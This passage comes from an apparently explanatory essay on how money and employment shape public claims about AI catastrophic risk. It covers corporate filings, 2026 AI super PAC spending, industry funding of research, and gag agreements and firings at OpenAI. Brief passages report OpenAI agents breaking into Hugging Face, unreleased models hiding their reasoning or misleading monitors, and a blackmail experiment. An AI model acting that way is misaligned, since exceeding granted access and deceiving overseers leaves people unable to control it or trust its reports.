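For most of these companies, the most likely explanation is that the risk isn't relevant to their business. A food manufacturer that uses AI to forecast sales can do very little about misalignment, and its shareholders would not expect to read about it. Some of the other companies are probably indifferent. Companies in industries that the experts considered extremely vulnerable to a particular risk usually didn't mention it, although they had reason to care.

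Suppression is most plausible among the developers of general-purpose AI. Of the 13 in the top 100, 11 acknowledged discrimination as a risk and only two acknowledged misalignment. Yet these developers mentioned 8.1 risks on average, far more than other kinds of company, which is evidence against their hiding danger in general. People already sue under anti-discrimination laws, so lawyers have a stronger reason to mention discrimination than misalignment. Showing suppression would require evidence that managers stopped employees who wanted to disclose misalignment. Saeri and colleagues looked only at public documents, which can't provide that evidence.

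Their sample also left out OpenAI and Anthropic, because neither was publicly traded. Anthropic has since mentioned existential risk in its S-1, so including the private labs would have made the industry look more forthcoming. The researchers disclose that an Australian bank paid for the study and reviewed its design. They also disclose that some of the companies they studied help to fund their research group, though those companies probably did not welcome the results.

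### Paying for reassurance

Companies and investors can also buy advertising. Build American AI is the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, an election committee that OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz helped to fund. In November 2025, Build American AI announced a $10 million campaign for a single national AI law to replace state rules. The campaign focused mostly on jobs, economic growth and competition with China, more than on rebutting fears of catastrophe. Leading the Future's leaders were more direct, warning that lawmakers must not be "distracted by demagoguery that would cause us to fall behind", NOTUS (2026) reported.

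Because Build American AI is a nonprofit, it doesn't have to name its donors. It can run "issue ads" that praise or criticize a politician as long as they avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat". According to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), a website that tracks political spending and campaigns against it, Leading the Future endorsed 16 Republican state legislators in May 2026 and supported them through awareness campaigns by Build American AI, with no public record of the cost. NOTUS found that Leading the Future, which must name its own donors, had given Build American AI $5 million, so the site is not quite right to call the group's donors "entirely hidden". If Build American AI spent the full $10 million, at least half came from later transfers or from donors the public can't identify.

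The donors paid to amplify views they already held, much as campaigners against superintelligence commission sponsored videos. It is unknown whether the advertising works. Americans were still wary of AI in 2026, and Huang himself complained in March that its popularity was falling.

### Skeptics without a stake in the companies

Many skeptics have no such investments to protect. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, surveyed fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Of the 80 who answered, 92.5 percent expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years or never to arrive. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell objected that the survey asked when superintelligence would come, not whether it would be dangerous. The fellows may also have been wrong about the timing, since AI has advanced much faster than their answers implied. But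 they answered more than six years before ChatGPT, when few of them could have expected to profit from reassuring the public.

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept that extinction by a rogue AI is possible but consider it very unlikely, partly because AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. An AI could do without humans only if mining, shipping, manufacturing and construction were all automated, and each step toward that would give people a chance to intervene. They compare the demand to make extinction a global priority with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell justifies a life of religion. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the reasoning would let one remote danger outweigh every present one.

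Three of the four authors are academics in Montreal, and the fourth, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, is a vice president at Google. His job gives readers a reason for caution, but Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, signed the extinction warning that the essay criticizes. Their employer's interests can't explain both positions. It is harder to rule out the academics' interests, because the academics argue that attention and research money are limited, and some of that money could go to people like them.

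Skepticism about extinction risk does not always serve AI companies' interests. The clearest counterexamples are researchers who study present harms, some of whom call extinction a distraction but demand stricter rules on data, labor and discrimination. Emily Bender dismisses talk of extinction but wants the companies to answer for what their products do now. Timnit Gebru, who shares much of that view, lost her job at Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper she coauthored with Bender on the harms of large language models.

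### The market for skepticism

Skeptics can still earn money from their views. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *The AI Con* in 2025, and Nirit Weiss-Blatt and other critics write newsletters, some of which have paying subscribers. The sums are usually modest. A hypothetical author who earned $3 a copy and sold 50,000 copies would make $150,000, which is little compared with a founder's stake in an AI startup. But readers who pay to hear that AI is overhyped may leave a writer who changes their mind, just as readers who pay for warnings might.

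Foundations also fund research on present harms. Gebru started her institute in 2021 with $3.7 million from the Ford and MacArthur foundations and others. In November 2023, ten foundations announced more than $200 million for AI work in the public interest, including protecting workers and democratic rights. In October 2025, a similar group, Humanity AI, promised $500 million over five years. That averages $100 million a year, less than a third of the $351 million Coefficient Giving reported for AI safety and related work in 2025.

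Like Coefficient, these foundations mostly support people who already agree with their priorities. Gebru published research on bias in facial analysis software in 2018, three years before her institute existed, so its donors did not create her concern. But the grants make such work more common and more widely heard, and an organization that relies on them could lose funding if it decided that extinction was the greater danger.

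## Election spending by AI companies and investors in 2026

Congress will decide whether a single federal law replaces the AI laws of California, New York and other states, and people with money in AI spent more than a year trying to influence who was elected to it. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker run by the writer Molly White showing that AI groups had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats by November 5, 2026, two days after the election. Most of this came from two opposing networks, Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws, and Public First, which wants stronger safeguards.

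### The committees and their legal forms

Both networks work mainly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Super PACs must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Each network also includes a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, which doesn't have to name its donors but can't make election campaigning its main activity. Meta runs its own committees and, for state races, also uses a "527" organization, a type of group that reports to the tax authorities instead of the FEC.

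| Group | Legal form | Does it have to name its donors? |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and its arms Think Big (for Democrats), American Mission (for Republicans) and Building the Future | Super PACs | Yes |
| Build American AI, Leading the Future's advertising arm | 501(c)(4) nonprofit | No |
| Public First and its arms Jobs and Democracy (for Democrats) and Defending Our Values (for Republicans) | Super PACs | Yes, but a donor can be a nonprofit that keeps its own donors secret |
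| Public First Action | 501(c)(4) nonprofit | No |
| Meta's Forge the Future Project | 527 organization | Yes, to the tax authorities |

### Who paid for Leading the Future

Four people gave $75 million of the $80.8 million that the Leading the Future network had reported raising, or about 93 percent, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page of White's tracker that dates from early December 2026. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z, each gave $25 million in two installments, in August 2025 and February 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million in September 2025.

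The network has claimed much more. In April it announced that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The difference may include gifts to Build American AI, which aren't public, and promises that donors didn't keep. Brockman reportedly canceled a second gift of $25 million.

By early December the network's super PACs had spent $37.6 million on 50 federal races. Half of this supported Republicans and 28 percent supported Democrats. Nearly all of the remaining 22 percent went to defeating one Democrat, Alex Bores.

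### Who paid for Public First

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. In its July announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that neither gift could be used "to influence the election of any candidate" at any level of government. It had not mentioned this restriction in February, and for two months newspapers assumed that its money would pay for campaign ads. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that the company disclosed the restriction only after the magazine asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Anthropic therefore had a legal reason for the restriction, though it may also have had other reasons.

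The restriction has less effect than it seems to, because Anthropic's money can pay for work that other donors would otherwise have to fund. The donation may also raise the amount the nonprofit can spend on elections. Lawyers have usually read the tax rules as requiring a 501(c)(4) to keep political activity below half of its spending, though the limit could turn out to be stricter. If other donors gave $40 million and Anthropic gave nothing, the nonprofit could spend just under $20 million on elections. With Anthropic's $40 million paying for all the educational work, it could spend nearly all of the other donors' money on elections without Anthropic breaking its word.

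Public First Action also received money from other donors, and said on June 30 that it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). People at Anthropic also gave directly to the super PACs, where the company's restriction doesn't apply. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists about $3.2 million from six of them between May and June 2026, including $1 million from chief executive Dario Amodei and $400,000 from safety researcher Jan Leike. By October 22, the network had spent $23.3 million on 14 federal races, more than half of it to support Bores.

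### Meta's committees

Meta put $65 million into four committees, its largest election investment so far, and then took back at least $25 million. Anastasakos (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*, relays a New York Times report that the American Technology Excellence Project returned $22 million of the $45 million it had received to the company in July and August. Meta's California group returned $3 million of its $20 million in August. A spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and would not explain them.

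Meta has concentrated its spending on the states, where legislators were writing laws on AI and data centers. Its California group spent about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra, the Democratic candidate for governor. ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project* shows that the Meta group of that name took in $2.75 million and spent $1.36 million between January and March 2026. Totals compiled from FEC filings include none of this money. *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) calculates from disclosures up to late October that Google, Meta and other technology interests supplied at least 20 percent of contributions to outside groups in California's legislative races. These companies also care about privacy rules, electricity and taxes, so their state spending can't be counted as an effort to dismiss catastrophic risk.

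### New York's 12th district

The two networks spent $50.7 million on congressional primaries, including $21.3 million (42 percent) for or against one candidate, Bores, the state legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. He was running for a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan, so the winner of the June primary was almost certain to go to Congress. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), published in The Intercept, drew both spending figures from FEC records.

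Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $13.2 million for him. Two other AI-focused groups also supported him, bringing total spending in his favor to nearly $19 million, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). His AI-funded supporters outspent his AI-funded opponents by more than two to one, but he finished a close second.

Neither network got the result it had paid for. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future kept Bores, who had written an AI safety law, out of Congress but did not elect an opponent of such laws. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, told Fortune (2026) that Bores's backers had wanted to be able to say "they elected a vocal AI regulation champion". As of late June, this was the only race in the country where the two sides had opposed each other.

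It is hard to say whether the $8.2 million spent against Bores caused him to lose, because the primary had several candidates and heavy spending on both sides. The attacks may have hurt him, but they also gave him national publicity and probably attracted money from people who disliked them. Public First Action attributed its surge of donations in June to anger at spending against candidates who favored regulation.

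White told NPR the day before the primary that a new member of the House has little influence on AI legislation, and that the super PACs were mostly "sending a message to other candidates" (Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026)). If Leading the Future could end one politician's career, legislators in other states might decide that an AI safety bill wasn't worth the trouble. This kind of suppression would be very hard to detect, because a bill that nobody introduces leaves no record.

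Candidates' later behavior suggests that the message didn't persuade them. Sledge told colleagues on a podcast in late October that candidates in the general election were competing to look like the stronger supporter of AI safety and regulation. Bores argued that the spending had shown AI to be a leading political issue. But these were the candidates who chose to speak, and they had seen polls showing that voters agreed with them. An incumbent in a quiet district could still have drawn the opposite lesson.

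### Safe seats and contested seats

After the primaries, both networks became much more cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, partly because the total includes the primaries. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26, about 31 percent of it on competitive races. Public First had spent $1.1 million, nearly all of it within a few days.

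Leading the Future then increased its support for Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina. Stan put that support at $4.8 million by election day, out of roughly $10 million that the network spent on the general election. The $4.8 million was about 6 percent of the $79 million that all AI groups spent on the 2026 elections, slightly above the earlier 5 percent figure. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

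Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign finance, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public hated data centers. One survey supports this explanation, although a rival super PAC that wants tougher regulation paid for it. About three-quarters of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said they would be less likely to support a candidate who had help from an AI super PAC. Public First also held back, even though voters mostly agreed with its aims. It may have used up most of the money it was allowed to spend on elections, or worried that voters would resent any money connected with AI.

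On November 3, most of the Republicans whom either network had backed in the closest races lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. Voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) concluded that anger about data centers had helped some Democrats. But Democrats won control of Congress, so many of these Republicans would probably have lost with or without AI money. The results show that the money couldn't overcome a bad year for the party, but they don't show that it drove voters away.

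### Why win rates mislead

A political committee can improve its record by giving to candidates who are certain to win. Leading the Future copied the methods of Fairshake, the crypto industry's network, and shares a strategist with it. After the election, a Fairshake spokesman claimed victory in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how large the effect of backing sure winners can be by separating the races Fairshake's candidate was expected to win from those either side could have won. White's count differs slightly from the spokesman's.

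| Races Fairshake spent on | Number | Won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was the favorite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| Total | 92 | 84 | 91% |

Fairshake won 84 of the 92 races after spending $154.5 million, about half of it on candidates who lost. Someone who backed the same 74 favorites and tossed a coin to choose sides in the other 18 races would expect to win 83, or 90 percent.

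White (2026) also counted the two industries together in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. The side that crypto and AI groups supported had lost nine of the 12 competitive races decided by the morning after the election. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. These dollar totals are very weak evidence about AI, because crypto groups had put $64 million into a single Senate race in Ohio.

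Outside money could decide who wins a safe seat, because the primary may be the real contest. Fox News reported that Leading the Future planned to spend $1.5 million on Republican primaries in three reliably Republican districts in Georgia, Montana and Iowa. However, President Trump had already endorsed two of the three candidates it planned to support, and a network that follows his endorsements will back many winners without changing the outcome. Measuring the network's influence would require comparing its candidates with similar ones it didn't support.

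Donors may also support candidates in safe seats to gain influence after the election. Members of Congress who win easily tend to stay for years and rise to lead committees, and a contribution that didn't affect the result may still give the donor access to them. Sledge suggested in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) that the aim might be "to buy themselves a few friends in Congress", since a few members can be enough to block a bill.

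### Ads that didn't mention AI

Kolina Koltai of the investigative group Bellingcat examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the ads often didn't mention AI. Advertising would have been the obvious place for the donors to persuade the public that AI was safe or dangerous, if they had wanted to. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one Leading the Future ad that praised a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, and another that praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also ran ads in Texas for a Republican and a Democrat that took opposite views of Trump.

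The omission makes sense for a committee that wants to win, because voters in a party primary care more about Trump than about model evaluations, and Seismic's survey had already found extinction to be the weakest of six themes for campaigners. Some ads did raise the subject, including one that Public First Action ran in New Jersey, which urged viewers to ask their congressman to "stand strong for AI safeguards". But overall, the networks' spending did little to amplify either argument about catastrophic risk. It favored politicians who already leaned the donors' way, gave the donors access to them, and showed other politicians what could happen if they opposed the donors.

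Leading the Future and Public First, which Anthropic backs, both bought ads about Trump, which fits poorly with two accusations against the AI industry. People who say that fear is the industry's best sales pitch would expect Public First to spend heavily on frightening voters, and people who say that the industry protects itself by denying the danger would expect Leading the Future to spend heavily on denials.

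The networks also match the two positions on risk less closely than their rivalry suggests. Brockman and his wife gave nearly a third of the money that Leading the Future has reported raising, and he later co-signed OpenAI's proposal to limit how capable AI becomes. A person can oppose state laws and still think that AI might be catastrophic, so his donation is poor evidence of his views on the danger.

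Donors on both sides had money at stake: a16z's founders through its AI investments, the Brockmans through OpenAI, and Anthropic's employees through their shares in the company. Strict rules could also hurt Anthropic, so its employees' gifts to Public First are somewhat harder to explain by greed, though they might expect rules modeled on Anthropic's existing practices to hurt its rivals more. The gifts are also too small to prove anyone's sincerity. The Brockmans gave $25 million, less than a tenth of one percent of Greg Brockman's roughly $30 billion stake in OpenAI. A law that changed the company's value by one percent would raise or lower the value of that stake by about $300 million, 12 times what they gave.

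### What the filings leave out

Public First discloses less than Leading the Future about where its money comes from, but more about where it goes. According to filings that Koltai reviewed in October, Public First Action gave $24.3 million to the network's three super PACs. The super PACs correctly reported the nonprofit as the donor, but the nonprofit doesn't have to disclose its own donors. Anthropic says the money wasn't its own. Voters in New York's 12th district therefore saw millions of dollars' worth of ads for Bores and could not find out who had paid for most of them.

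The public record identifies Leading the Future's largest donors but not most of its suppliers. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarizing Sledge's findings, says that American Mission had reported paying $17.4 million to one newly created Delaware company and Think Big $21.3 million to another, for services ranging from ad production to consulting. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the FEC in May that this arrangement conceals which consultants, pollsters and advertisers the network employs. Leading the Future says its methods are legal.

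Reporting deadlines leave another gap in disclosure. Building the Future, the network's committee for candidates who support data centers, began running ads in mid-October and spent $2.51 million on Graham's campaign. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* had fundraising figures only through September 30 and showed no money raised by the committee. South Carolinians could see the ads before they voted, but they couldn't learn from the tracker who had paid for them. The FEC also could not have ruled on the watchdog's complaint before the election, because in late October it had too few commissioners to act.

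## How research sponsorship, salaries and equity bear on what researchers say

Researchers who advise legislators and reporters about AI often don't have to disclose their funding, unlike super PACs, which must report their donors to regulators. Many of these researchers have received grants or salaries from companies that sell AI. Employees of AI companies may also own shares worth more than many years of pay.

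### Professors with company money

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) was an early attempt to count professors' ties to large technology firms. The title of the paper, which first circulated in 2020, alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry campaign to recruit scientists. Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of 267 tenure-track computer science professors at Berkeley, MIT, Stanford and the University of Toronto for evidence of money from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

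They could trace the research funding of 149 professors, and 77 of them (52 percent) had won a grant or award from one of the companies. When they also counted student fellowships and past jobs, 125 of 148 professors (84 percent) had a financial tie. These percentages exclude professors whose funding they couldn't trace. Of all 267 professors, the shares would be 29 and 47 percent if none of those excluded had ties, and 73 and 91 percent if all of them did.

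Abdalla and Abdalla worried that companies' money gave them influence over people who study AI's effects on society. Among professors with known funding, 19 of the 33 who had published on AI ethics had won company grants, as had 48 of the 83 who worked on AI of any kind. Both shares are 58 percent, so companies seem to have funded AI researchers in general without singling out ethicists.

The ties also do not show that money changed anyone's conclusions. Abdalla and Abdalla did not compare what professors with and without ties had written, and they counted even an old internship as a tie. They say they are not questioning anyone's integrity, but argue that long exposure to a company's outlook can influence people unconsciously, as drug company money seems to in medicine. On catastrophic risk, the direction of any such influence is unclear, since Google employs both a signer and a critic of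 the extinction warning.

Later studies cover many more papers. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched nearly 10,800 papers from three leading conferences between 2015 and 2019. Between 15 and 20 percent of the papers written entirely by academics thanked a company, but only three papers in the full set had an explicit conflict-of-interest statement. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) gives lower figures for direct funding: industry funded 0.6 percent of papers at top AI conferences in 1998, 11 percent in 2020 and 9 percent in 2022, while governments and nonprofits funded far more.

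Company employees have also become more common as authors. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on how computers process language. About 28 percent had at least one author from a company, and the share was more than a third in 2024. Academics who take no company money may still need company products. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) found that 87 of 100 papers from a 2022 conference used a model that someone else had trained, and companies make nearly all such models. The paper doesn't treat this as proof that companies have captured the field, because nobody knows what academics would have studied otherwise.

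The most detailed evidence on disclosure comes from research on social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in Science, Nature and other prominent journals. Forty-nine percent had ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X recent enough for the journals' rules to require disclosure, but only 20 percent of the papers disclosed a tie anywhere in the text. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes authors who named a company as their funder but declared no competing interests in the same paper, probably because they thought the money was irrelevant.

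Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found that company ties were unusually common in research on people who share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. They can't show that money caused the difference. Companies could have produced it just by choosing to support researchers whose topics and methods already suited them.

### What AI companies study about safety

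Money can influence the choice of topic more directly inside the labs. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They asked whether research on each topic would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful.

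The most common topic, covered by 39 percent of the papers, was training models with human feedback. In the basic method, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers like the ones they prefer. Researchers developed it to make AI safer, but it also makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to offend customers. Another 24 percent were about interpretability.

Delaney and colleagues identified three topics that companies had neglected and would probably have little more reason to study in future. The first was "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to deceive or otherwise behave badly so that they can study the behavior. The second was the dangers of many AI systems interacting, and the third was systems that are safe by design, for example because someone has proved mathematically how they will behave. Together these topics accounted for three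 of the 80 papers. Commercial incentives may explain the neglect, since a demonstration of deception can embarrass the company that publishes it, and a company that makes interactions between AI systems safer shares the benefit with its rivals.

Part of this forecast now looks wrong. In 2025 Anthropic published its blackmail experiment, the kind of demonstration that Delaney and colleagues thought companies had little reason to produce. They had deliberately left the values of employees and executives out of their analysis, which may explain the error. People who think that fear helps sell AI would say instead that Delaney and colleagues misjudged the incentive.

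Published papers are also an incomplete record, because companies keep some safety research secret. The three labs, for instance, had published nothing on AI control, which Redwood Research developed with philanthropic grants. Even if every company paper is accurate, the public can end up knowing most about the problems that are profitable to solve.

### How a job can keep a warning quiet

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade those who signed to mention that it existed. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether former employees were silent because they had no concerns or because they had signed.

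Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticize OpenAI, even though refusing put his vested equity at risk. After Vox reported on the agreement, Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to equity, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents that bore Altman's signature and allowed OpenAI to cancel vested equity. Within days OpenAI said it would not do so and released most former employees from the promise. Kokotajlo could not have known this would happen when he refused, so the change doesn't weaken the evidence that he was sincere. The promise would have silenced complaints about pay or bad management as well as warnings about catastrophe.

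Former employees have also described restrictions on what they could publish while at OpenAI. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of AGI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left that October, complained of increasingly tight limits on what he could say in published research, according to Fortune (2024). He also hoped to be more persuasive from outside, because people often dismissed warnings about AI risk "as hype when they come from industry". He had shown Altman a draft of his post about leaving, which makes a personal grudge less likely. Still, both men had chosen to leave, and colleagues who were satisfied with the rules had less reason to talk about them.

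In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat published in full. They asked AI companies to stop banning criticism, let staff raise concerns anonymously with regulators and outside experts, and not punish people who went public when other routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws mainly protect people who report crimes, and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. OpenAI replied that it valued rigorous debate and already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). California's SB 53 has since given some of these employees legal protection.

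An employee can also lose his job for raising concerns. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* relays Aschenbrenner's account that the company had earlier given him an official warning for sending the board a memo about protecting OpenAI from espionage, and had questioned him about the loyalty of his safety colleagues before firing him. OpenAI denied that it fired him because of his security concerns.

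Geoffrey Hinton's account of leaving Google in 2023 shows that an employee may hold back out of consideration for an employer, without any threat. Hinton, then 75, said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and added that Google had acted very responsibly. He was already alarmed when he resigned, so leaving changed what he felt free to say more than what he believed. He also gave up less than a younger researcher would have, because he was past the usual retirement age and had sold a company to Google ten years earlier.

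### The October 2026 firings

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company brought in the evaluator METR to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August, and about a month later news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI first said they had broken its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

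ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's account and a different one that the researchers gave in a letter to the company's safety oversight groups. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping advanced AI open to monitoring, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from the material he shared. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

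Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. The company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies, called the matter a "breach of trust", and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out.

Each account suits the side that gives it, because a company would rather be seen punishing a leak than a warning, and a dismissed employee would rather be seen as a whistleblower than as someone careless with secrets. Both accounts could be largely true if the three broke a confidentiality rule while doing safety work. OpenAI has not said publicly what they shared, so outsiders can't judge whether dismissal was reasonable. Knowing how the company has treated employees who mishandled similar information for reasons unrelated to safety would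 help them judge.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI's comments about their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, because their former colleagues know that three people lost their jobs and that one blames his dealings with an outside evaluator, but may not have seen the evidence against the three.

### What employees say anonymously

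Anonymity removes some of this pressure. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) relied on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said in November that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some of these models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

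Employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow down releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt it.

This is useful evidence about sincerity, because anonymous sources gain no fame and have no customers to impress. Anthropic had also just sold shares to the public, so employees who owned some could lose money if investors took the report seriously. But worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter than people who aren't worried. Mills doesn't estimate how many employees share the fear, and "many" could be a small minority of the thousands who work at the two companies. A cynic could add that a story about models too powerful to release makes both companies look good, even if the sources were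 sincere.

### The incentive to stay worried

Safety researchers also have reasons to keep believing that the danger is serious. Their jobs exist because other people believe it is, and their reputations rest on their writing about it. A safety researcher who decided that catastrophe was very unlikely would cast doubt on years of her own work and perhaps her friends' work. If she worked for a nonprofit that depended on a few grantmakers, she might also need to change careers.

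A safety researcher at an AI lab might lose more money by speaking out about the danger of AI than by ceasing to believe in it. If she changed her mind and could train and test language models, she could probably move to a product team and keep her shares. If she spoke out, her warning would be unlikely to affect the share price much, but she could lose her job and any unvested shares. Money therefore mostly gives her a reason to keep quiet about the danger, while her standing among other safety researchers gives her a reason to insist on it. Nobody has measured which incentive is stronger.

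### What surveys show about affiliation and belief

If employers strongly influenced beliefs, people in industry and academia should answer surveys differently. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published papers at a leading conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for four of them.

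| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Academics and people in industry gave similar answers, but safety researchers' answers differed. Those in industry were slightly more likely to call the risks overstated, as expected if their salaries influenced them, but they were also the least likely to call safety work a waste of time. The groups are very small. All nine averages for the safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge that also paid for the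 survey.

Field also found that the respondents who knew least about safety ideas were the least concerned, and suggested that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Sixty-three percent knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. But the link was weak. Familiarity with this idea had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in that belief.

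The same pattern could appear even if reading about safety never persuaded anyone, provided that people already worried about AI were more likely to read about it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of 100 researchers are already worried, and that 18 of them have read about safety, compared with 7 of the other 70. Then 72 percent of the 25 who have read about it are worried, compared with 16 percent of the 75 who haven't. A survey would show a strong link between knowledge and concern, although nobody had changed their mind. The response rate of about 10 percent could strengthen the pattern if people who were both informed and worried were the most willing to answer.

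Field's survey included a small experiment that also gives little support to the idea that knowledge makes people more concerned. Respondents read a randomly chosen passage, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Their opinions moved slightly toward concern, but not enough to rule out chance. But a few minutes of reading is a weak test compared with years of study.

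*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) also compared academics with other people, using a poll of the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the 25 from academia did not differ significantly from the other 64. This is almost no evidence about the influence of money, because only eight of the 25 were faculty members or researchers, the 64 included 13 retired people, and Kestin and Soares did not ask whether anyone worked on AI. Everyone had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, given by Soares himself.

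### Following the same people

Kestin and Soares questioned the same people twice, which could help separate selection from distortion. The audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster rose from about 50 percent to about 70 percent. They measured the effect of one evening, but researchers could follow people for several years as they change jobs. Bosten and Kleinberg similarly propose comparing what authors publish before and after they join a company.

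The table shows how such a study might turn out, using invented estimates of the chance of catastrophe.

| Group | Average estimate at the start | Two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who then joined an AI company | 14% | 11% | −3 points |
| Researchers who stayed at universities | 8% | 10% | +2 points |

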